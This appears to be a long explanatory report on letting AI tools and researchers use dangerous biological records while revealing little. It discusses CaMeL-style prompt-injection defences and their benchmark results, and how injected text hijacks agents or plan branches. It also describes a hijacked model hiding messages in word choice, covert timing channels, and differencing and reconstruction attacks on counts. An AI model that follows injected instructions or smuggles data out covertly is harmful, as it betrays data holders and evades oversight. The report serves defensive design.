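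The interpreter also labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against written policies before every call. One policy for a banking assistant requires a new password to come from the user, so the interpreter blocks the change if the password came from an email.

Without the labels, private data can leak even when planning and reading are split. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a plain dual-LLM agent and shows that hostile text can't add a call to the plan. But that text can make the reading model copy private notes into a reply the plan already included. A "laboratory staff only" label would let the interpreter block that reply from going to a partner hospital.

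Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office workspace, Slack account, bank and travel service. It also has 35 goals that an attacker might pursue through hostile text. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the ordinary tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49 of the 97. In 22 others, the plan didn't accomplish what the user had asked under either CaMeL or their own extension of it, so a better planning model would probably raise the score. They didn't run the model without CaMeL, so their result doesn't show how much the defence reduced the model's usefulness.

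Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that these defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent, citing the original papers on CaMeL and a similar system, FIDES. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because an undefended agent in real use should ask a person before every consequential action, while a defended one has to ask only about actions it can't clear under its policies. Their own agent, which has access to the policies when it plans, completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without human help and cut requests for approval by a factor of up to 1.9.

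*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent attack figures, from a rebuilt version of AgentDojo in which several agents share each task. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent. Without CaMeL, 36.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

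In every attack that got past CaMeL, one agent correctly treated a piece of text as data, then passed it to another agent, which treated it as an instruction. A modified version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it. The laboratory would face the same problem if its tool passed results to a hospital's AI assistant.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured usefulness on a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, with 112 multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. They ran these tests without security policies, so the drops come from separating planning from reading, and real policies could lower the success rate further.

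Policies can make a system less useful. *SPA* (2026) describes another system that plans before it reads. With the plan fixed but no labels, four of 949 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded. Adding label checks stopped those four but cut usefulness from 53 to 29 per cent, mostly because the checks rejected harmless plans that fed untrusted text into sensitive tools. In this test the labels added little protection beyond the fixed plan and caused most of the loss in usefulness. Whether stopping the last four attacks justifies that loss depends on what they would have done. For a calendar assistant it may not, but the laboratory can't accept a leak of its hazard list.

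*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a system in which one agent explores untrusted material and passes only short hints to another, which acts on them. The system cut attack rates substantially in tests and keeps more of the AI's usefulness than one with a formal guarantee would, but the lack of a guarantee makes it a poor fit for records this dangerous.

The laboratory should lose less than these benchmarks suggest, because they test general assistants, whose next step often depends on what they have just read. The laboratory needs only three plans, so its staff can write them by hand, test them and do without a planning model. Users then can't request anything outside those three plans.

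### What a fixed plan leaves open

A fixed plan can still go wrong if it contains a choice. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. They found that false information could make an agent follow a harmful branch that the planner had written. Suppose the laboratory's plan for flagging unusual cases includes the step "If the note describes a test sample, skip it." An attacker could keep a real case off the list by describing it as a test sample in the note, without causing any call that breaks a rule. The laboratory could instead take the test-sample label from its own registration system, where an outside clinic can't change it.

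Some tasks can't be done unless somebody relaxes the rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found such cases when it compared CaMeL with a mathematically verified design on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and it also found further holes in CaMeL's defences. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of relaxation. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification releases restricted data. The laboratory's counting function declassifies information every time it runs, because it releases a total computed from secret records, and somebody has to decide that this is acceptable.

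CaMeL checks each tool call separately, so it has trouble enforcing rules about order, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer". Nikolaou and colleagues extended it into CaMeLoT, which checks the whole plan before anything runs. They wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's AI assistant, and CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They had chosen the seven rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows that the two systems differ in the kinds of rules they can enforce, but it is little evidence of how often such plans occur. Rules about order matter most where software can change physical equipment. For example, a power plant might allow an AI tool to draft a work order only after an engineer has confirmed the fault.

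### When harmless functions combine

A checker that approves each call separately can approve a harmful sequence. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, when neither step is forbidden on its own. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that is only allowed to search for files and move them. Hostile text could make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

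The laboratory could run into this problem by adding one function. Its flagging function returns record numbers, which mean nothing to an outsider. Suppose that, to chase missing paperwork, the office staff ask for a function that takes a record number and returns the name of the clinic that sent the sample. Each function looks harmless alone, but anyone with both could list the unusual cases and look up which clinic sent each one, which is close to having a map of where dangerous samples are.

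The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of approved functions. Three functions make three pairs, ten make 45 and twenty make 190, not counting longer sequences or different orders of calls. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for dangerous combinations at the design stage, including those that arise when several agents each hold one permission. An organisation can then redesign the permissions or require a person to approve their combined use.

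The laboratory could also separate the two functions. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege to each task, so a session for following up on paperwork would not include flagging. This stops a hijacked model from combining the two functions, but a person could still write down the record numbers in one session and look them up in the next, so the laboratory should also avoid giving both functions to the same account.

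Controlling what a user learns over weeks of permitted requests is harder. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* mentions one system, GAAP, that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits the total use of information according to the task it was meant for. They consider this the least satisfied of their seven requirements. A query budget is a crude substitute because it counts questions without accounting for what they reveal together.

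### How the list grows

Approved lists tend to grow because every request for a new function comes with a good reason, while the risk is spread across combinations of functions that nobody is considering. Tools are also easy to find. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 and found that a growing share take actions instead of only reading information.

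The number of valid calls to a function can also grow without changing the list of approved functions. The counting function has 21,600 valid calls. If an epidemiologist asks for a breakdown into ten age groups, it will have ten times as many, and many of the counts will be very small, but the list will still show three functions. A function called "run query" that accepts any text would make the list almost meaningless, so the laboratory needs to approve the permitted arguments as well as the function names.

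*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool a model can see as authority the model holds all the time. It proposes granting high-risk tools only when a task requires them and the user is entitled to them. This makes a long list of approved tools less dangerous at any given time, but the list is no easier to review, and someone still has to define "high-risk".

### Who approves a new function?

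Neither the person who wants a function nor the person who builds it should approve it. In the laboratory, three people could share the decision. The official responsible for the records would decide whether the function's answers may be released, a biologist would judge what someone could do with them, and a security engineer who didn't write the code would look for ways to misuse the function. Each should be able to refuse alone, since a function that is safe as software may still be biologically dangerous. At a power plant, the engineer responsible for the equipment would take the biologist's place.

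For the clinic lookup, these people would first want to see real cases in which the existing tools weren't enough. Paperwork is a weak reason to involve an AI model, because a clerk with a plain database could find the clinic. If the cases justify the function, they would then need its error rate on records with known answers, the results of an independent attempt to misuse it, including with hostile notes, and a review of what it reveals when combined with each function already on the list. That review would expose the problem with flagging. They might then approve the lookup for two office staff who can't see flagged cases, with a limit of 20 lookups a day and an expiry date for the approval.

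Approval should apply to one exact version of a tool. Surapani and colleagues point out that a tool's description can drift from what its code does. They recommend recording a fingerprint of the approved version and reviewing the policy whenever it changes.

People can't give this much attention to every call. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who are asked to confirm too often start approving mechanically, so reviewers should spend their time on new functions and unusual requests and leave the routine counts to the checker. Reviewers can let an approval expire if the log shows that nobody has used the function for months.

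## How much can a restricted answer reveal?

Even when the checker works perfectly, every answer from the laboratory's tool releases some information. The simplest way to gauge the risk is to calculate the most information an answer could carry. A choice among k labels carries at most log2(k) bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. An answer of "match" or "no match" therefore carries at most one bit, and a choice among four labels carries at most two.

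If each answer is one of four labels, 10,000 answers carry at most 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes, which is about a page of plain text. Free text can carry far more. If a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token can carry about 16.6 bits and a 500-token answer about 8,300, so three such answers can hold more than all 10,000 labels. Ordinary prose carries much less because most strings of tokens are gibberish, but the upper limit still holds if a hijacked model chooses its words to carry a hidden message.

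The laboratory can calculate a limit for each function. A count between 0 and 1,023 carries up to 10 bits, so an epidemiologist who uses her whole budget of 40 counts receives at most 400 bits a day. At that rate, copying a 10-megabyte file through the counts would take more than 500 years. The flagging function can reveal more per answer. A list of 20 record numbers out of 50,000 can carry about 312 bits if the model sets their order. Having software sort the list before release takes almost no computation and reduces the limit by a fifth, to about 251 bits.

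These limits are most useful against bulk copying. They measure how much information an answer contains, but not how important it is. A single yes or no can be enough for an attacker if it reveals whether a particular waterworks is vulnerable, while a long answer about the waterworks' opening hours might carry thousands of bits and harm nobody. The laboratory therefore also has to assess how useful each answer would be to someone who wanted to misuse it.

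### Covert channels

The calculation also assumes that information leaves only in the answer. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a program from passing its user's data to anyone else. He imagined a customer running someone else's program. The customer would have evidence if the program gave wrong results, but would usually see no sign if it leaked the customer's data to the program's owner.

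Some of Lampson's leaks used files that both sides could reach. The operating system can block these leaks fairly easily once its designers have found them all. More subtly, the program could encode data in the amount of the bill, since the program's owner receives a copy. It could also signal to another program by varying the computer's load, as neighbouring containers can in principle. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, because its purpose is to carry information, and the load a covert one.

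Complete isolation would stop these leaks, but Lampson thought it impractical because a useful program has to call on the operating system. He proposed instead that the customer decide what goes into each channel and that trusted system software enforce the decision, slowing the program down if necessary. If this slows the program too much, the customer can accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity.

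The laboratory's tool has similar channels. If a partner hospital can distinguish 16 response times, the timing of each reply can carry four bits, four times as much as "match" or "no match". Releasing every reply after the same delay closes this channel, but then every user waits as long as the slowest query takes. Error messages also add capacity, because a function that can return "match", "no match", "refused" or "timed out" has four labels instead of two.

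Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. For the laboratory, this means starting each request with a fresh copy of the model, so one hospital's sample can't influence the answer another hospital receives. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system, so a calculated limit covers only the channels somebody has thought of.

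### Two harmless counts

Permitted answers can also reveal a secret when a user compares them, a technique called differencing. Suppose a safety regulator has a tool that counts facilities with a certain fault. A user asks how many facilities in a county have it and gets 12. The user then asks for the count excluding a town that has only one facility, and gets 11, so that facility must have the fault. A second answer of 12 would have shown that it didn't.

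A common safeguard withholds counts below, say, five, but both of these counts are well above that. Rounding to the nearest five works better here because 12 and 11 both become 10, but it fails for 13 and 12, which become 15 and 10. The checker could compare each request with the user's earlier ones, but two users could each ask for one count and share the answers.

Differencing can work even with a single question if the records change. A hospital that requests the same count just before and just after its own patient's sample enters the records may learn that patient's result. The laboratory could update its counts once a month so that many new records arrive together, but this would delay the detection of an outbreak.

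The county trick does not work on the laboratory's counting function because no two valid calls count the same record. Each of the 21,600 valid calls covers one infection, one region and one month, so subtracting one count from another does not isolate any record. An option to leave out a named clinic would remove this protection, and very small counts are a problem even without that option.

### Reconstruction from many answers

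*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) treats a database as a row of n secret bits, such as whether each of n facilities has a particular fault. Each query counts how many facilities in a chosen group have the fault. The paper shows that with enough answers, an attacker can recover nearly the whole row, even if every answer is slightly wrong.

The attack works by elimination. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains that the attacker looks for any set of secrets that fits all the answers. Suppose a guess wrongly clears a large group of facilities. One possible query counts exactly that group. The answer would be zero if the guess were right, but the true answer is far from zero. Small errors can't hide the gap, so the attacker rejects the guess. The attacker asks every possible query, so they don't need to know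 in advance which one will expose the mistake.

If each answer about n records is off by at most αn, any guess that the answers don't rule out is wrong about at most 4αn records. With errors of up to 5 per cent of n, the attacker recovers at least 80 per cent of the secrets. However, this version of the attack needs 2^n queries, which for 100 facilities is a 31-digit number.

Dinur and Nissim's second attack is much more practical. The number of random queries it needs grows only in proportion to n, and an ordinary computer can process the answers. But the answers must be more accurate, with errors well below the square root of n. For 10,000 records the square root is 100, so answers accurate to within a few records could reveal almost everything.

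Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Some of the researchers who wrote *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* successfully attacked Diffix, a commercial query system whose designers had tried to prevent reconstruction by adding less noise than the theory suggests is necessary. Cohen and colleagues consider the US Census Bureau's 2018 attack on its own statistics much more significant. Muralidhar (2022) reports in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that the Bureau's researchers claimed someone with an accurate outside file could identify 179 million people, about 58 per cent of the population, from the 2010 tables. He objects that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit those tables, and that each gives people different identities. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) also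 points out that many different databases may fit the same published statistics.

This objection matters for published tables, whose contents the attacker can't choose. It is less reassuring for an interactive tool that lets users combine criteria freely, because a user can keep asking until few alternatives remain. Cohen and colleagues note that the attack works with queries that combine several ordinary attributes, such as eye colour, hair colour and month of birth. They add that some families of queries resist it, including histograms, which count records in separate categories. This resistance is a good reason to keep the laboratory's 21,600 counts as the histogram they now form.

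Preventing reconstruction doesn't guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a database that answers every question using only a random half of its records. Nobody can reconstruct the unused half, but the answers may reveal everything about the people in the half that is used.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what answers can reveal about any one record. A program M that answers questions about a database is differentially private if

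Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible answers. Pr means probability, and ε (epsilon) is a number that the data holder chooses. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. Anyone who sees the result learns very little about whether that record was there.

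Software usually meets this condition by adding random noise. For a count at ε = 0.1, the standard method changes the answer by about 10 on average, up or down. The regulator's tool might then return 19 for the first question and 4 for the second, and the user couldn't tell whether the missing facility had the fault.

A user can reduce the noise by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers. With 100 answers, the error shrinks from about 10 to about 1. Under the basic composition rule, which accounts for this repetition, the epsilons of separate answers add up, so 100 queries at 0.1 each give a total of 10. The limit is then a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which is too loose to protect anybody. Tighter accounting methods give a lower total if the data holder accepts a small chance that the limit fails.

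A data holder can set a maximum total ε and stop answering when a user reaches it. This limit accounts for how much each answer may reveal, unlike the laboratory's budget of 40 counts a day. At ε = 0.1 per count, those 40 counts would add up to a total ε of 4 a day. The limit would also have to apply jointly to users who pool their answers.

The noise makes differential privacy a poor fit for the laboratory's daily work, because an error of 10 would hide an outbreak that begins with three cases. The method is better suited to large totals, such as the number of infections in a country over a year.

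The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. The basic version covers one sample, but an outbreak may produce 50. The limit for all 50 is 50 times as large, so at ε = 0.1 it is 5, and the factor rises to about 148. A power company with thousands of log entries from each plant would need to treat all the entries from a plant as one record and add much more noise.

Differential privacy's most serious limitation for dangerous data is that it is designed to reveal general patterns. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) describes a private statistical database as one that lets an analyst learn about the population as a whole while protecting individuals. If 9,000 of 10,000 facilities share a fault, a noisy answer of 8,993 is as useful to an attacker as the exact figure. A collection of pathogen records might similarly show that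 one trait goes with more severe disease. No single record contains that finding and removing one wouldn't change it, so differential privacy does not hide it. This is the benefit of the method in medical research, but in biosecurity the general finding may be what the data holder needs to protect.

### Why a tool that only scores can still help an attacker

A tool that returns only a number can be unsafe even though it proposes nothing, because the number can guide a user's search. For example, if a lock with four dials of ten digits each only opens or stays shut, a thief may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If it also shows how many dials are right, the thief can work on one dial at a time and needs at most about 40 tries.

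A scoring model can also guide a search by someone who gets candidates from elsewhere. The user submits a batch, keeps the candidates with the best scores, varies them with other software and submits the next batch. The approved function only scores candidates, while the search happens outside the sandbox, where the checker can't inspect it. The scores can be imperfect, since even a modest tendency to rank better candidates higher can save a lot of work. The risk depends mostly on whether the score measures something an attacker wants.

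*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sorts tools into tiers of risk. Its example for the lowest tier is a model that predicts or scores whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules. But its list of misuse scenarios includes tools that predict the properties of pathogens. Like the protein model, such a tool might return only a number, but its predictions could help someone identify what would make a pathogen more harmful.

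The examples are consistent, because the framework rates what a tool could help someone do. It also gives a higher risk rating to tools trained or tested on new experimental data and to tools that work across many organisms. Still, a label such as "scores interactions" isn't enough to rate a tool, because the same list includes models of how pathogens interact with their hosts, which could also be scoring tools. A data holder has to check what the score means and which inputs the tool accepts.

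Several restrictions can make a score less useful for a search. The tool could return one of three broad bands instead of a number with three decimal places, which cuts the capacity of each answer from about 10 bits to 1.6 and hides small improvements. It could also refuse inputs outside the approved task and limit how many candidates a user may submit. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that even simple monitoring of the number and pattern of queries could flag unusual use. A vaccine researcher may also submit thousands of similar candidates, so a flag is only a reason to ask questions. Neither the restrictions nor the monitoring works once a user has downloaded the model.

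### Systems built to answer little

Nuclear inspectors and companies that make DNA face narrower versions of the laboratory's problem. Each needs the answer to one question about something secret, and engineers have built systems that reveal little else. Some use the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything more.

| System | What it hides, and from whom | What still comes out | What people must still trust |
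|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead inspection with an information barrier | The warhead's design, from the inspector | Pass or fail | The electronics that measure the warhead and decide |
| Zero-knowledge warhead comparison | The warhead's design, from the inspector | Whether the object matches a reference, and more if the owner cheats | The reference warhead, and the guarding of objects and detectors |
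| SecureDNA | The order, from the key servers and the database; the hazard list, from the DNA maker and the database's operator | The result, the order's length and some details of any match | The DNA maker, the people who compile the list, and enough of the key servers |

**Warheads.** An inspector who verifies a disarmament treaty wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. The owner can't let the inspector see detailed measurements, because they would reveal the design. An information barrier is an automated system that measures the object, analyses the result internally and displays only "valid" or "invalid".

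Limiting the answer to one bit is relatively easy, but building an information barrier that both sides trust has proved difficult. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues explain that both sides have reason to distrust the electronics, because the owner might tamper with them so that a fake passes and the inspector might use them to spy. The test itself can also be sensitive. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that a checklist of warhead attributes has to describe real warheads, so the list may be secret too.

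Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid the electronics in 2014, and Philippe's team, which included Glaser and Goldston, tested key parts of it. The method compares an object with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through it into a set of detectors, where some of the neutrons form bubbles. Before the inspection, the owner secretly preloads each detector with bubbles. Suppose a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles in one detector and 900 in another. The owner preloads the first with 700 and the second with 300. If the object is genuine, both detectors end with about 1,200, the number they would show with no object there. The inspector sees the same total in every detector, apart from random variation, and learns nothing about the design.

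A dishonest owner could prepare detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the inspector randomly assigns the sets of detectors to the objects, including the reference. Philippe and colleagues calculate that with ten objects, and a 10 per cent chance that a mismatched one passes, the owner's best strategy of this kind succeeds 19 per cent of the time. Repeating the test lowers that figure. Cheating is also risky for the owner, because a mismatch leaves a visible pattern that may reveal something about the objects.

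The experiment used blocks of aluminium and steel in place of warheads, and tested only one viewing angle and one neutron energy. It confirmed a matching pattern and could detect significantly different ones, so the principle works, but the team hadn't shown that the method would work in a real inspection. The method also needs a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that the inspector picks from a deployed missile, and guards to prevent swaps. Even valid results can leak a little information over many inspections, because random errors in the owner's original measurements recur in every preload. The owner can reduce this leak by measuring more carefully.

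*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to the warhead records that countries would exchange. The work so far consists of a software prototype and simulations. Inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the object in a container is the warhead described in the record.

**DNA orders.** SecureDNA is closer to the laboratory's comparison function. It checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of hazards while keeping both the orders and the list private. Customers' orders may contain trade secrets, and the list could help someone who wants to avoid detection. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it works:

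1. The DNA maker's software cuts the order into short pieces and disguises each one with a random value.
2. Several separate key servers apply their shares of a secret key to the disguised pieces, which they can't read.
3. The DNA maker's software combines the results and removes the disguise. Each piece is now a scrambled code that depends on the key.
4. A database compares the codes with hazards scrambled in the same way and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

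The key is necessary because the pieces are so short that, with ordinary scrambling, someone could scramble every possible piece and look up the codes. Each server holds only a share of the key. In one arrangement, any three of five servers can do the calculation together, and an intruder who controls two learns nothing about the key. The servers replace their shares regularly, so an intruder would have to control three at the same time.

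The system reveals more than the three labels. Whoever runs the database can see the length of the order and may notice that different customers' orders have parts in common. If there is a match, they can also see which scrambled entries matched. For hazards that are already public, the DNA maker also receives details of the match so that staff can review it. The key servers limit how many pieces each DNA maker may check. As with the laboratory's query budget, the limit is there because someone with unlimited questions could gradually work out the list.

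This secrecy adds little delay. Baum and colleagues report that a typical check finishes faster than most web pages load. In their own test on about 67 million DNA letters from commercial orders, more than 99 per cent of sequences passed. But SecureDNA can't stop a DNA maker who skips the check or ignores the result.

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) examined SecureDNA independently in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. Without breaking the encryption, they found a weakness in how the system's parts verified one another's identity. SecureDNA fixed the weakness in version 1.1.0. They conclude that sound mathematics isn't enough without careful engineering and key management. SecureDNA's developers told them that monitoring is the main defence against abusive queries, but the monitoring software isn't public, so outsiders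 can't check its quality.

The two teams also disagree about how important it is to keep the hazard list secret. SecureDNA's developers played down the need for secrecy, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Sherman and colleagues still consider it important, and note that a much simpler system would be enough if the list could be public. The developers' argument is strong for well-known pathogens but weaker for newly discovered hazards, which the developers themselves treated as an exception. The laboratory could use a simple check for public hazards and stricter protection for the rest.

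### Specifying what may flow

Warhead inspection and SecureDNA are unusual because their designers could state the permitted answer in a sentence. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) offers a vocabulary for specifying what may be revealed in more complicated work. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

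They divide the problem into five parts, which the laboratory could use as headings for a specification.

| Part | What it means | What the laboratory might require |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Whoever processes the information can't read it | The tool's operators can't read a partner hospital's sequence |
| Output privacy | The recipient can't work backwards from the answer to the data | Counts never overlap, and very small ones stay inside |
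| Input verification | The recipient can check where the data came from | Each clinic signs its notes electronically |
| Output verification | The recipient can check that the right calculation took place | Each result comes with a signed record of the hazard list's version |
| Flow governance | The people with a stake in the data control any change to the rules | The records official, the biologist and the security engineer can each refuse a new function |

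Distinguishing input privacy from output privacy helps to show what a product leaves out. Confidential computing, for example, hides records from the owner of a rented computer, which provides input privacy but not output privacy. Differential privacy provides only output privacy. A vendor could truthfully call either one "privacy-preserving", but the laboratory would still need the other.

Trask and colleagues also explain why people so often share more than they need to. One reason is that facts are often hard to separate. A driver's licence proves that someone is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows their name and address, and nobody would trust a date of birth cut out of the card. Cryptography can now prove that someone is old enough without revealing the rest. Another reason is that whoever receives a copy of information can usually do what they like with it, and no technology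 completely solves this. Appointing an overseer creates another problem, because the overseer sees everything and somebody has to watch them too. Techniques that let an auditor run agreed tests on hidden data can reduce this problem.

Trask and colleagues wrote in 2020 that calculating directly on encrypted data took a lot of computing even for fairly simple tasks. Splitting a calculation among several parties needed less computing but many more messages. Comparing scrambled codes, as SecureDNA does, takes little computing, but running a large language model takes an enormous amount, so the laboratory is more likely to use ordinary isolation for the model and cryptography only for the comparison function.

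A precise specification can still permit something harmful. Trask and colleagues describe a company that analyses people's online activity in perfectly encrypted form, adds differential privacy and then uses the findings to manipulate them. The laboratory could also permit harm by approving a function that reports which traits are associated with severe disease. The biologist would have to refuse this function because the technical safeguards would not block it. Every record would stay hidden, and an authorised user would receive a correct, verified answer.

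## How can scientists use dangerous biological data they may not take away?

A short list of functions works for a laboratory that asks the same questions every day, but research is less predictable. A vaccine scientist may not know her next question until she has seen the answer to the last one, and she may want to train her own model on restricted records. She can do this work in a trusted research environment (TRE), a secured facility where approved users run their code on the data and only checked results leave. Health researchers already use TREs to study patients' records, and in 2026 a group of biosecurity researchers proposed using them for the most dangerous pathogen data.

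### How OpenSAFELY works

OpenSAFELY is a TRE for the records that family doctors in England keep. A team at the University of Oxford built the software, and NHS England is legally responsible for the service. The records stay in the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two largest suppliers of electronic health records to the National Health Service. According to OpenSAFELY, a project goes through these steps:

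1. The researcher proposes a project that is likely to benefit the public, and NHS England decides whether to approve it.
2. She writes her code using dummy data, which are invented records with the same structure as the real ones.
3. Once the code runs without errors, software packs it into a container and sends it to the data centre. It runs there on the real records, which she never sees.
4. A public log shows who requested the job and when it ran.
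5. She views the finished tables and graphs inside the secure environment, checks them for anything that could identify a patient, and asks for their release.
6. At least two trained checkers grade each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. A file leaves only after they have approved it.

The checkers have passed an exam and, like the researcher, have no direct access to the records. They finish most requests in under seven days. That is reasonable for a study that takes months, but an epidemiologist tracking an outbreak would be better off with a counting function that returns results immediately.

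OpenSAFELY removes names, addresses and dates of birth from the records, but someone who could browse them might still find a celebrity's entire medical history by searching for facts that newspapers have reported. OpenSAFELY prevents this by keeping researchers away from the records altogether. This restriction also helped to win over the British Medical Association, the Royal College of GPs and the privacy campaigners medConfidential, all of whom had objected to earlier national schemes.

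Researchers write their code without seeing real records, so OpenSAFELY can publish the code without exposing a patient. It does so no later than 12 months after the code first runs on real data. Its permanent log also shows who released each result, according to OpenSAFELY's technical guide. A TRE for pathogen data might not be able to be this open, because a team's code could reveal which dangerous property it was studying. A regulator might have to read the logs on the public's behalf.

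Another drawback of dummy data is that they can't be used to test whether an AI model learns anything useful, only whether its training program runs. The vaccine scientist would need many attempts on the real data, and would have to wait for checkers each time she wanted to take results out.

### The Five Safes

OpenSAFELY's designers followed the Five Safes, five headings for designing access to sensitive data: safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs. A range of British TREs have adopted them, according to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023). In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues turn the headings into four requirements for TREs that hold pathogen data by combining people and projects.

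| | In OpenSAFELY | Proposed for pathogen data |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people and projects | Trained users, and projects with a likely public benefit | Strong login checks, approval of both the researcher and the institution, and a contract that prohibits dangerous aims |
| Safe data | Records without names, which researchers never see | A hazard level for each dataset, and only the data the project needs, as summaries instead of raw sequences where possible |
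| Safe settings | Code runs in the data centre that already holds the records | Isolated machines with no incoming internet connection, controlled software installation and secure graphics processors |
| Safe outputs | People check each file for patient information | The same check, plus screening for dangerous sequences, laboratory instructions and design advice |

The hypothetical laboratory's tool restricts users to approved functions, but a TRE lets them write their own programs. Anderson's panel found in 1972 that a system allowing this was very hard to secure. A TRE therefore depends more on choosing trustworthy users and checking what they take out.

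Checking results is also harder for pathogen data than for medical records. A privacy checker can follow simple rules, such as withholding any count below a set number. A biosecurity checker has to judge what a result would help someone do, and a table with no patient data may still be dangerous. This work requires biologists as well as statisticians, and probably more time per file.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

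Putting all biological data through such a process would make little sense. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much each type of data might help an AI model gain dangerous abilities. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond. Each level adds controls to those of the level below it.

| Level | Data, in general terms | Access | Examples of added controls |
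|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open | None, though a provider may monitor use |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual use |
| 2 | The behaviour of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that identify a leaked copy |
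| 3 | The harmful traits of viruses from families likely to infect people | Approved uses only | A TRE, confidential computing, decoy records |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more harmful than their natural forms | Users screened in advance | A TRE with facial recognition and fuller records of where data came from |

The restricted levels cover only viruses, so the laboratory's records on salmonella, a bacterium, would be at level 0, although privacy law would still protect the patients. Restricting only virus data may be too narrow. Jaime Yassif of NTI supports tiered access but considers it an open question whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader range of biological data.

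The move from level 2 to level 3 matters most, because at levels 3 and 4 the data stay in the TRE and researchers cannot take a copy away. Up to level 2 they can, so the controls mostly help the provider vet users and trace misuse. Some of these controls are unproven. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that hidden marks may not survive editing, and that alerts for unusual use produce false alarms unless the provider knows what normal use looks like.

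The proposal covers only newly created data. Once data are on the open web, nobody can recall them, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out. Level 1 would therefore do nothing about the many viral sequences that are already public. The higher levels could achieve more, because much of the data they cover would come from future experiments that take money and expertise.

### Does withholding data weaken a model?

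The levels depend on the idea that a model's abilities come from its training data. Results from two biological models support this. The open version of ESM3, which generates proteins, was trained without viral proteins and was noticeably worse on tests involving viruses, with little loss elsewhere. Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, but none from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. It did poorly at predicting how genetic changes would affect human viruses.

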